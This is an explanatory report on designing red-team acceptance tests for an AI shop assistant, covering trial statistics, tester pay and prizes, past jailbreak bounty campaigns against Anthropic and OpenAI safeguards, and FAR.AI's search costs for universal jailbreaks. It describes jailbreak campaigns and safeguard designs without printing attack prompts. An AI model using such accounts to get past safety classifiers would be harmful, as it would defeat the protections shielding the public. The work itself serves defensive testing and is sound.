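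The payment account shows that money moved, but not whether the refund was unauthorised. For most attempts, a program can check this by comparing the payment with the policy and the order records, but a person will need to judge some. For example, the courier's record might list a parcel as delivered but have no signature, while the tester reports it as lost. The red team will want to call the refund unauthorised, and the engineer who built the assistant will want to call it legitimate.

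*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition in which automated graders gave quick first verdicts and human experts from the AI Security Institute handled appeals. At DEF CON in 2024, a "vendor panel" ruled on hackers' reports of flaws in the language model OLMo. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), the panel had to adjust its criteria during the event. Changing criteria partway through is tolerable in an exploratory exercise, but in an acceptance test it would let the owner move the pass mark after seeing the attacks.

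The shop therefore names an outside fraud examiner before the test starts. For each disputed refund, the examiner sees the chat, the order records and the policy of 2 March, but not the automated verdict or how close the route is to meeting the mark. If the policy doesn't settle the case, the examiner records the gap, and the attempt doesn't count for either side.

### How many trials

Luck affects any count of successes, so the number of trials should depend on the error rates the owner can tolerate. Timm and colleagues calculate the number of trials this way in their model of what a jailbreak costs to find. They want an 80% chance of confirming a jailbreak whose true success rate is 85%, and at most a 5% chance of confirming one whose true rate is only 75%.

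In n trials, the observed rate varies around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.75 this is 0.433/√n, and for p = 0.85 it is 0.357/√n. On a normal curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and 80% lie above a point 0.842 standard deviations below it. The cut-off must satisfy both conditions:

0.75 + 1.645 × 0.433/√n = 0.85 − 0.842 × 0.357/√n

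Rearranging gives √n = (0.712 + 0.301)/0.10 = 10.13, so n is 102.6, which rounds up to 103. Halving the ten-point margin would roughly quadruple the number of trials.

The cut-off for these error rates is 85 successes out of 103, or about 82%. If the cut-off were 78 successes, just over 75%, a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% would reach it nearly half the time. The leaderboard uses 72 requests and a cut-off of exactly 75%, so it gives less protection against borderline cases.

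These error rates suit someone who wants to avoid announcing a jailbreak that isn't there, but they allow a 20% chance of missing one that works 85% of the time. An owner deciding whether to launch should usually want a small chance of missing a bad route, even if this means more arguments about borderline ones.

The shop can't run 103 trials on every idea, so it sets a simpler pass mark. The assistant fails if any route produces an unauthorised refund in at least 15 of 20 trials. The testers write the route down first, and each trial uses a new chat and an order they didn't use while developing the route. Each route gets one set of 20 trials. Without that limit, a route that works half the time would have about a 19% chance of reaching 15 at least once in ten sets.

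The table compares this mark with a lower one of 5 successes in 20, assuming that trials are independent and the grading is correct.

| How often the route really works | Chance of at least 15 in 20 | Chance of at least 5 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0 | 4% |
| 25% | almost 0 | 59% |
| 50% | 2% | 99% |
| 75% | 62% | almost 100% |
| 85% | 93% | almost 100% |

Requiring an attack to work in 15 of 20 tries is lenient towards the assistant. A route that works half the time would be useful to a thief, but it meets this mark only about 2% of the time. Even a route that works 75% of the time meets it only about 62% of the time. Poor grading would make the test more lenient still. If the shop relied on a text grader that missed 23.6% of successes, the 62% would fall to about 8%.

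The lower mark would fit the shop's worry better, though it would sometimes fail the assistant over a route that works one time in ten. If the shop keeps 15 so that nobody can blame a failure on luck, it should still report every route that succeeded at least once, with its count out of 20. Whoever approves the launch can then see that a route worked 11 times and consider what 11 refunds in 20 attempts would cost.

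## Hiring and paying the attackers within a fixed budget

Once the shop has a pass mark, it needs people who will try hard to make the assistant fail. It can pay them by the hour, offer prizes for the routes to failure they find, or combine the two. Hourly pay buys a known number of hours, but a tester earns the same whether or not they work hard. A prize costs the shop nothing unless somebody succeeds, but good testers have other offers and may turn the work down if they think their chance of winning is too low.

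### What a prize is worth to a tester

Suppose the shop pays no wages and offers a single $10,000 prize for a route that meets the pass mark. Ten people each consider spending 30 hours on it. Each has a 10% chance of finding a route, and if several succeed, the shop draws lots. In general, if n people search and each succeeds with probability q, then

chance that a given tester wins = (1 − (1 − q)^n) / n

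There is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten testers succeeds. They share that chance equally, so each has a 6.5% chance of winning the $10,000 prize. The prize is therefore worth about $650 to each tester on average, or $22 an hour for about 30 hours of work. These figures assume that a successful attack is possible. If the testers think there is only a 50% chance of that, their expected pay falls to $11 an hour.

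Even a specialist who is three times as likely as an ordinary tester to find a route, competing against nine of them, could expect only about $65 an hour if a route exists. Someone who normally charges $200 an hour would stay away, though people who enjoy the work might take part anyway. The prize would have to be about $46,000, most of the shop's budget, to match a wage of $100 an hour for ordinary testers.

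Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, model contests in which people search only if their expected winnings cover their costs. They show that inviting more people can make it less likely that anyone succeeds. Suppose the prize is $10,000, and a search takes $4,500 worth of time and has a 50% chance of success. If the shop invites one person, that person expects to win $5,000 and takes part, so the chance of success is 50%. If the shop invites two people and both search, each expects to win only $3,750, which doesn't cover the cost. If they reason alike, each takes part 40% of the time, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 36%.

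*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), which models how hard hackers work as well as whether they take part, similarly finds that each hacker puts in less effort when more people are looking for the same kind of flaw. Hourly pay avoids this problem because a tester's earnings don't depend on who else is searching.

### Why an unclaimed prize is weak evidence

Besides saving money, a prize seems to put a price on breaking the system. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defines a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A company can put a lower bound on this cost by offering a fixed reward for every new vulnerability and repairing each one until the reports stop. Anyone who believed they could find another for less than the reward would try, so the cost to break should be at least the reward.

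This works only if capable people know about the offer, have access to the system and can judge their own odds. Paying for every vulnerability, as Schechter's company does, also matters. If a contest pays only the first person to succeed, testers must consider that someone else may win, so they may not look for a flaw even when finding it would cost less than the prize.

Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, show how to estimate how much searching a prize buys. In their model of a contest open to a very large crowd, people join until their combined costs equal the prize money they can jointly expect to win. Suppose the shop offers a $10,000 prize and there is a 50% chance that a route exists. Each search costs $1,000 in time and has a 30% chance of finding the route if one exists. On average, about three people take part, however many hear about the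 contest. If a route exists, they miss it 42% of the time.

If each search had only a 10% chance of finding an existing route, the first person to consider entering would expect to win $500 for $1,000 of work. Nobody would enter, and the prize would go unclaimed even if the assistant had many vulnerabilities. Real contests usually attract some people who attack for fun or reputation, which is a good reason to count them and log what they do. Without such a log, an outsider can't tell whether hundreds of people tried to win an unclaimed prize or nobody did.

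Gersbach and his co-authors suggest planting a flaw and offering a prize for finding it too. The shop could leave an expired voucher code working in the test copy. With $5,000 on a planted flaw that every searcher is sure to find and $5,000 on a real route, the average number of participants in the example rises from three to seven, and the chance of missing an existing route falls from 42% to about 12%. This costs more because the shop will almost certainly pay for the planted flaw, whereas it would often have kept the original prize. A planted flaw also shows roughly how many people are searching seriously. The shop could publish a hash of the flaw's description beforehand, so that testers can later check that it was planted and not a real flaw the shop wanted to pay less for.

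### Who finds the flaws

The best data on prizes come from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting ordinary security flaws. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the top reward in one of its programs, from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that flaws in the most sensitive category rose from 6 in the 18 months before the change to 20 in the six months after it. Across all categories, a doubling of the average payment was associated with only about 20% more flaws per month.

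The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them were very productive, and experienced researchers moved towards the most valuable targets. Google launched a separate program for its cloud products in the same half-year, which complicates the comparison. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud flaws, the increase in the total disappeared, but the increase in the most valuable flaws remained.

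Other programs also depend on a few people. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) discusses two large sets of bounty data in which the 7% of participants who found ten or more flaws collected 1,622 bounties and the other 93% collected 2,523. Even the leading participants earned modest pay. The top seven in Facebook's program made an average of $34,255 a year from it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security*. At the shop's $100 an hour, that is about 340 hours of work.

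Each person also finds fewer flaws over time. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of 35 bounty programs, found that a researcher's expected payoff falls with each further flaw, and that researchers tend to move on to newly launched programs. In a later version of the study, the chance of finding a flaw decays as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the program's launch. By week ten the chance would be about 40% of what it was in week one, and running a program for twice as long would uncover only about 50% more flaws. Because the study had no data on hours worked, it can't show whether the decline occurs because flaws become harder to find or because people lose interest.

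An owner who offers prizes must also choose carefully what to reward. At Generative Red Team 2, the 2024 DEF CON exercise on the language model OLMo, the organisers raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 after the first day. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that many participants were submitting single bad outputs, which are easy to get because a model that gives an acceptable output 99% of the time will still give a bad one about once in 100 tries. The organisers wanted evidence of a systematic fault that would require changes to the model card, the document describing what the model does and where it fails.

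They kept a $50 award for participants who found a valid example but hadn't shown a wider pattern. They also rejudged all the earlier reports and paid more than 20 bounties. Most were for jailbreaks, so they excluded jailbreaks from the $50 award for the rest of the event. The shop's pass mark requires 15 successes in 20 trials, which already deals with this problem as long as the prizes follow the same rule.

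### Anthropic's challenge of February 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers with a bounty for invited testers. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom 183 were active. Testers had two months and could win up to $15,000, but nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions.

To estimate how much work this represented, Anthropic paid participants $50 for each survey they completed about their hours, whatever number they reported. In its paper on the prototype, Anthropic estimated a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The upper figure is more than twice the lower one, so there is a lot of uncertainty about how much work the bounty produced, and that work was the main thing it was meant to supply.

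From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack an updated system protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize money until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to get answers to all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

No team passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four teams did so over the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid the four teams $55,000 in total, including prizes it added for the two that didn't qualify under the original terms. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of attack. The prizes came to roughly $15 per hour, whereas paying $100 an hour for the same time would have cost $370,000.

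The 339 are only the users who passed at least one level. In total, 13,960 users tried the system, and they had more than 800,000 chats over an estimated 10,000 hours or more. The smaller group is probably the better measure of serious effort, but the choice changes the apparent hourly price by a factor of nearly three. The challenge also made the attackers' work easier in some ways. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week, although it says it would do so against real attackers.

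A shop shouldn't expect these prices. Few people would spend a week attacking a refund assistant for the glory of it.

### Four later campaigns

Anthropic then ran bounty campaigns against four versions of its safeguards. The top prize in each campaign was between $25,000 and $35,000. Participants estimated how long each attack they submitted had taken to develop. Cunningham and colleagues report the following results, where a high-risk vulnerability again means an attack that worked on at least six of the eight questions.

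| Safeguard system | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Time to find them, as testers reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious chats to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average |
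| A check on the model's internal activity, followed by a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours |

The paper gives total hours only for the last campaign. Anthropic estimated 1,736 hours by dividing the query logs into five-minute blocks. Such logs are more reliable than memory but can miss time spent thinking or writing away from the system. At the shop's rate of $100 an hour, those hours would have cost $173,600, about five times the top prize.

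Effort varied a good deal between campaigns, so Cunningham and colleagues mainly compare vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The rate fell from 0.019 for the first system to 0.005 for the last, though with so few vulnerabilities found, some of the difference may be luck. They exclude queries from users whom the filters refused 5% of the time or less, because some participants may have been using the model for something other than attacking it.

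Anthropic also changed the terms before the last two campaigns. It raised the top prize to $35,000, increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks, and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Each especially detailed answer increased the payment by 5%. Four of the eight questions were new, and participants received the four old ones, with their scoring rubrics, to practise on. They also had to document how they developed their attacks.

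These changes seem sensible, but they make the campaigns harder to compare. The practice questions and larger top prize probably helped or encouraged the attackers. But a tester whose attack worked on six questions had less reason to submit it, even though it would still have counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The new questions could also have been easier or harder than the old ones. An owner who wants to compare one version with the next should keep the prizes and at least some of the questions the same, or also test the old version under the new terms.

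### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 opened to applications on 23 April 2026. It covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. OpenAI promised $25,000 to the first person whose universal jailbreak got the model to answer all five biology questions, and could choose to pay smaller awards for partial successes. Participants had to be trusted testers or pass vetting, and a non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications.

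On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the bounty would become an ongoing private program and raised the reward to $50,000. The increase applied to GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on 27 July, after which only GPT-5.6 was in scope. The announcement gave no figures for participants, hours or successful attacks.

Raising a prize can attract better testers, as it seems to have done at Google, but it can also teach them to wait. A tester who had a working GPT-5.5 jailbreak on 8 July would have done better to submit it two days later. Schechter recommends starting with a low reward and raising it, so that the company doesn't overpay for easy finds, and relies on competition to prevent hoarding. If one tester can find a flaw for $2,000 and another for $4,000, the first can't safely wait for the reward to go much above $4,000. Ozment's *Bug Auctions* analyses this scheme as an auction.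 In a small private program, though, testers may not know whether anyone else is close to finding the same flaw, and some will gamble on waiting.

For comparison, OpenAI's separate bounty for ordinary security flaws now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Someone good at both kinds of work might reasonably try that bounty first.

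### Opaque payouts and silent testers

OpenAI has another bounty, for safety problems such as an agent taking harmful actions. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises it for a lack of openness. When the post appeared, the program had rewarded six vulnerabilities since July 2025, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The most likely explanation for the few, small payments, according to the post, is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust. Too few people may also have known about the program, or OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay. Outsiders can't check because OpenAI doesn't explain which reports it accepts or rejects.

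Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the other large private program, leaves as much to the company's judgement. It offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale and at Anthropic's sole discretion. Participants may say they took part, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed.

There are good reasons to keep a working attack on biological safeguards secret, but Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, warned in a 2023 report that private bounties could pay people to keep quiet about failures they would otherwise have published. Secrecy also makes recruiting testers harder. A tester deciding whether to spend 30 hours on a prize would want to know how many people had tried, how many had won and why others had been turned down, and a company could publish those numbers without helping anyone build a weapon.

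### Many testers or long searches

The shop can afford about 300 hours of skilled work. It could hire three people for 100 hours each, thirty people for ten, or something in between. Each person finds less as the hours go on, and it is hard to know in advance who will be good. Both are reasons to hire a larger group. The top performer on the first version of Gray Swan's Arena, a platform for AI red-teaming contests, was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). A group of three chosen for their security certificates would probably not have included the lawyer.

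But thirty people with ten hours each would spend much of their time learning how the assistant works and trying the same obvious tricks. Judging by Anthropic's figures, serious attacks on strong safeguards often take around 30 hours, and one took 100. An owner protecting against weapons misuse should therefore hire fewer people for longer. The refund assistant is easier to attack, so ten people for 30 hours each seems a reasonable compromise.

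Skilled testers may also be harder to find now. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot did, and fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company's latest contest offers $300,000 in prizes.

Automation lets testers try more attacks in their paid hours. Once a tester has an idea, such as claiming that only part of an order arrived, a program can try it overnight in fifty wordings and on several kinds of order. Automated tests are less reliable for showing that no flaws remain. Before its public challenge, Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but people in the challenge still found a way through within a week. Cunningham and colleagues concluded from their later campaigns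 that relying only on synthetic tests risks tuning the safeguards to a limited set of cases. The shop should let its testers use AI agents as much as they like, provided a person directs the agents. Gray Swan has the same rule for its Arena and bars contestants who ignore an agent that is misbehaving.

### Screening before confirming

Checking what the testers submit can become expensive. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske cite a study in which fewer than a quarter of the reports to major bounty platforms were valid. AI has since made bad reports very easy to write. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, says that GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of such reports. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, describes a freeze at Google for similar reasons.

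Ten paid testers could easily produce 200 ideas. Suppose a full set of 20 trials costs $100, mostly for staff who prepare fresh orders and for the fraud examiner's time. Confirming every idea would cost $20,000. The shop instead runs four quick trials of each idea, at $5 an idea, and gives the full 20 only to those that succeed at least twice. If 40 of the 200 get through, screening costs $1,000 and confirmation costs $4,000.

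| How often the route really works | Chance of at least 2 successes in 4 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 25% | 26% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 75% | 95% |

The screen removes most of the flukes and keeps nearly all the routes that could meet the pass mark, but it loses about a third of the routes that work half the time. The shop should therefore list every idea that succeeded even once in screening, and spend any money left over on a full set of trials for each of the most worrying ones.

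### Splitting the $60,000

The shop decides to pay mostly wages, with prizes on top:

| Item | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $30,000 | Ten testers for 30 hours each at $100 an hour |
| Prizes | $10,000 | $6,000 for the first route to meet the pass mark, $1,000 each for the next two, and up to ten awards of $200 for routes that succeed in 5 to 14 of 20 trials |
| Computing and grading | $5,000 | Automated attempts, screening, confirmation and the outside examiner |
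| Reserve | $15,000 | Repeat tests after a repair or another change |

The wages make it worthwhile for a specialist to take part even if a find is unlikely. At the odds in the first example, the $6,000 prize adds only about $390 to a tester's expected earnings of $3,000, but it gives testers a reason to keep trying in the last ten hours. The prize is also more than the $5,000 that the attackers on the scoping page could offer for the same trick.

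The shop keeps a reserve because any repair creates a new version. If it had spent everything on version 14, it would have to launch version 15 untested or find more money. The drawback is that version 14 doesn't face a $60,000 attack. If the testers find nothing that earns a prize, the shop will have spent at most $35,000 on attacking it, including $30,000 for 300 hours of work. The acceptance record, which describes what the test covered and how it ended, should give those figures.

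The reserve might also tempt a tester who finds two routes to submit one and save the other for the repeat test, when there may be new prizes. The shop is well protected against this because every unauthorised payment appears in the dummy account, whether or not the tester reports it. The shop also keeps all the chats and pays nothing later for a route that already appears in them.

Testers paid by the hour may round up, so the shop also compares each tester's timesheet with the times of their chats. A tester who claims six hours on a day with two messages may have spent the time planning or writing a program, and should be able to show the notes or the code. The shop records both the hours it paid for and the hours with chat activity.

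Some testers will have the same idea. The prize goes to whoever recorded it first, and the others still get their wages. A coordinator reads the logs every evening and tells testers if someone else has already covered their approach. This saves time, but it may steer people away from a good idea that the first tester tried badly. The coordinator therefore leaves two people on anything that looks promising. When several testers find the same route independently, the shop should take this as a sign that customers could find it too.

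Finally, the contract lets testers publish the number of hours they worked and their results immediately, and describe a route once the shop has repaired it or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The shop publishes how many routes the testers submitted, how many it accepted and why it rejected the rest. Unspent prize money goes into the reserve, so the shop saves nothing by refusing a valid claim.

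## What finding nothing shows

Suppose the ten testers spend their 300 hours on version 14 and nobody finds a route that meets the pass mark. If skilled people usually needed ten hours to find one, 300 hours without a find would be almost impossible, so the shop can rule out a route that easy to find. But if a route takes 2,000 hours to find, a clean test is the most likely result, and the shop can't tell this assistant from one that has no route at all.

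### The rule of three

Start with separate trials. If each has a chance p of success and they are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting a series of operations with no complications. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

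The same reasoning applies when testing is measured in hours. If testers find routes at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). Setting this to 5% gives r of about 3/T. If testers find none in 300 hours, the upper bound on r is about 3/300, or one route per 100 hours.

The 100 hours is a lower bound on the average time it takes to find a route, though it is easy to misread as an estimate of that average. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, explains the same kind of bound for machines. If the average time between failures were any shorter than the bound, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure. In NIST's example, a system runs for 800 hours without failing, and the bound is 267 hours.

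A rate of one route per 100 hours is not very reassuring for the shop. Its scoping page describes two or three attackers working evenings for three months. Three people working two hours a night for 90 nights would put in 540 hours, so at that rate they would find about five routes. Even if they searched a third as efficiently as the testers, they would have an 83% chance of finding at least one. The shop would need about 31,500 hours of testing with no routes found, costing over $3 million, to show by testing alone that attackers as efficient as the testers had at most a 5% chance of finding one in those 540 hours.

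*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to published sets of harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. For 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. A model that answers one in 1,000 harmful requests would, by chance, still get through the 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT set without a failure 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

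Hours are harder to count than prompts. In the bounty on its prototype classifiers, Anthropic had to estimate the hours testers spent, partly from their own reports, which may have been too high. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the estimated 4,720 hours, so the upper bound on the rate of finding one is one per 1,580 hours. Across Anthropic's 90% interval for the hours, that bound ranges from one per 1,080 to one per 2,480.

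### An even chance of another clean test

An owner may also want to know whether the next team would find something. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out the equivalent for safety-critical programs. They represent an observer with no other evidence by treating every failure rate as equally likely beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more is then

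t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a second team as good as the first would have an even chance of finding a route in another 300 hours. The chance of finding nothing would be 75% for a 100-hour search and 25% for a 900-hour search.

Littlewood and Strigini call their starting assumption "rather unrealistic". It treats a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as being as likely as one between zero and one. Other ways of expressing ignorance give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on low rates, raises the estimated chance of a second 300 hours without a failure from 50% to 71%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and recommends using all the available information instead, since "it is better to be candid than conservative".

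That information has to be strong if the target is far beyond the length of the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and that has run for 1,000 hours without failure in a test. In one of their examples, an observer who believes after the test that the system meets this target must have given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours beforehand, so the test raised the observer's estimate only from 46% to 50%.

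### The team's detection power

None of these starting assumptions gives any weight to the possibility that the assistant has no route at all. The shop can include it by starting with a probability π that a route exists. It also needs the team's detection power d, meaning the chance that the team would find an existing route within the budget. Then

probability of a route after a clean test = π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

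If 100 of 200 assistants have a route, a team with 80% power catches 80 of them and passes the other 20, along with the 100 sound assistants. Of the 120 that pass, 20 are flawed, or 17%. A team with 30% power passes 70 flawed assistants and the 100 sound ones, so 41% of its passes are flawed. For each assistant that passes, both teams would report that they found no route in 300 hours.

| Probability of a route before the test | After a clean test, 30% power | 80% power | 95% power |
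|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 64% | 31% |

Skilled attackers have often broken other AI systems, so 50% may be too low a starting probability that a new assistant has an attack route. If the starting probability is 90%, a route probably still exists even after the stronger team finds none.

More hours increase detection power, but they help a good team more. At a constant discovery rate, doubling the budget raises 80% power to 96% and 30% power to 51%. With even starting odds, the probability that a route exists after the team finds nothing falls from 17% to 4% for the stronger team, but only from 41% to 33% for the weaker one. If the weaker team lacks a skill that the attack requires, extra hours may not help at all. The shop should therefore pay for better testers before longer contracts.

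Screening and grading reduce the power of the whole test. Suppose the testers would think of an existing route 80% of the time, but the route works on only three tries in four. It then has a 95% chance of getting through the shop's four-trial screen and, if it does, a 62% chance of reaching 15 successes in 20. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a power of 47%, so a pass leaves a 35% chance that such a route exists, rather than the 17% implied by a power of 80%. The shop would probably still see the route in its list of partial successes.

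The shop can estimate detection power by planting flaws in a copy of the assistant. If the testers find eight out of ten, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%. If there was a 50% chance that a route existed before testing, the chance that one remains after a test finds nothing could be from 2% to 36%. The estimate of detection power is also likely to be too high, because staff can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of.

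### When time runs out before anyone succeeds

A tester who finds nothing in 30 hours has still provided a measurement, because their time to first success is longer than 30 hours. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Discarding it or treating it as a success rate of zero would be wrong.

Suppose ten testers each had up to 30 hours to test an earlier version. Four found their first route after 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours, one fell ill after 15 hours, and five ran out of time. The four who succeeded took 15 hours on average, but that figure is too short because it leaves out the six who had not found a route. Counting those six as if they had succeeded when they stopped gives 22.5 hours, which is also too short.

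A survival curve uses each tester's record for as long as they were searching. It shows the share of testers who would still have no route after a given time. The usual method, called Kaplan–Meier, reduces the share at each success by the fraction of those still searching who succeeded:

| Hour | Still searching | Succeed | Share without a route afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
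| 12 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 18 | 7 | 1 | 69% |
| 24 | 6 | 1 | 57% |

The tester who fell ill counts in the first two rows and then drops out. The curve stops at 30 hours, with 57% of testers still without a route. If the discovery rate were constant, the best estimate of the average time to find a route would be the total search time (225 hours) divided by the number of successes (4), or about 56 hours.

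The curve for version 14 stays at 100% until it ends at 30 hours. Adding up ten 30-hour searches to make 300 hours assumes that a tester's tenth hour is as likely to produce a route as their fortieth. If every route takes at least 40 hours to develop, a hundred testers with 30 hours each would find nothing. This is a realistic worry, since one attack on Anthropic's filters took 100 hours.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses survival curves for automated attacks on AI agents, counting plans of attack instead of hours. The attacking system tries up to ten plans for each harmful task, with up to ten turns of conversation per plan, and stops at the first success. The paper also calculates the hazard, the chance that the next plan works if all the earlier ones have failed. To compare agents, it adds up the share of tasks broken within one plan, within two, and so on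 up to ten. Two agents that each give way on 60% of tasks have the same ordinary attack success rate, but the total is 6.0 for an agent that always gives way on the first plan and 0.6 for one that always does so on the tenth.

To draw such curves, the shop needs a log of every attempt, including the failures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends recording individual attempts and reporting failure rates for different numbers of samples. A model that refuses a request once may still answer it when asked again.

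A clean test is also less informative than one that finds a few flaws. NIST points out that 5 failures among 10 units give more information than 2 among 1,000. When failures are lacking, engineers often test under greater stress than normal use and convert the results. The shop could increase the stress, for example by switching off the fraud filter, and would learn something about the remaining defences. But it has no reliable way to convert 20 hours without the filter into hours with it. Littlewood and Strigini similarly object that stress is poorly defined for software.

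### FAR.AI's search through 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 includes both models that broke repeatedly and models that never did. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can combine into more than 100 million variants. They drew 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500 by hand. They then tried all 1,500 on each model in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every variant on every request would have cost too much, so they used three stages:

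1. Each variant faced eight requests per area and had to succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in the same area and had to succeed on at least half.
3. Those that remained faced all 72 requests in the area and had to reach the mark of 54 successes for a universal jailbreak.

The results for the four newest models were as follows. A variant counts once if it was universal in at least one area.

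| Model | Found among 1,000 random variants | Found among 500 expert variants | Cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Expert guidance raised the share of variants that worked from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5, and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A random search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled person would find. However, the expert mostly exploited the same weak spots as the random search. Across the ten pairs of model and area (two models, five areas), the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93.

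If none of 1,000 random variants succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share that work. Out of 100 million possible variants, 300,000 could still work, and the number could be higher because FAR.AI's graders miss some successes. The failure of all 500 expert variants against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence, although it depends on one person's judgement and leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

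A model with no universal jailbreak may still give harmful answers. Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times without any jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a harmful answer at least once to one of 36 technical cyber requests, and Grok 4.5 did so for 15 of the 180 technical requests across all areas.

### Putting a price on the search

The $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also model somebody who stops at the first success. This attacker picks candidates at random, tries each on eight requests, and tests the promising ones on 103. In simplified form,

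expected cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × D

Here c is the price of an attempt, and s is the share of candidates that pass the eight-request screen. N is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test. D corrects for near-duplicates.

In an example with 1,000 candidates and no duplicates, each attempt costs $0.10, 5% of candidates pass the screen, and 20 are expected to pass both tests. On average, the attacker makes 12.75 attempts per candidate and goes through 50 candidates, which costs about $64. The estimates for the real models are $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak.

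FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, while the single-attacker model gives $206. The $24 figure is apparently another average cost per find. The announcement also describes $58 as enough for an attack that got harmful information in every area tested, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

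When no candidate works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then set W to 3, which by the rule of three is the largest expected number of successes consistent with observing none. This gives the entry ">$14.2k" for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five areas, and for the other two models in biology.

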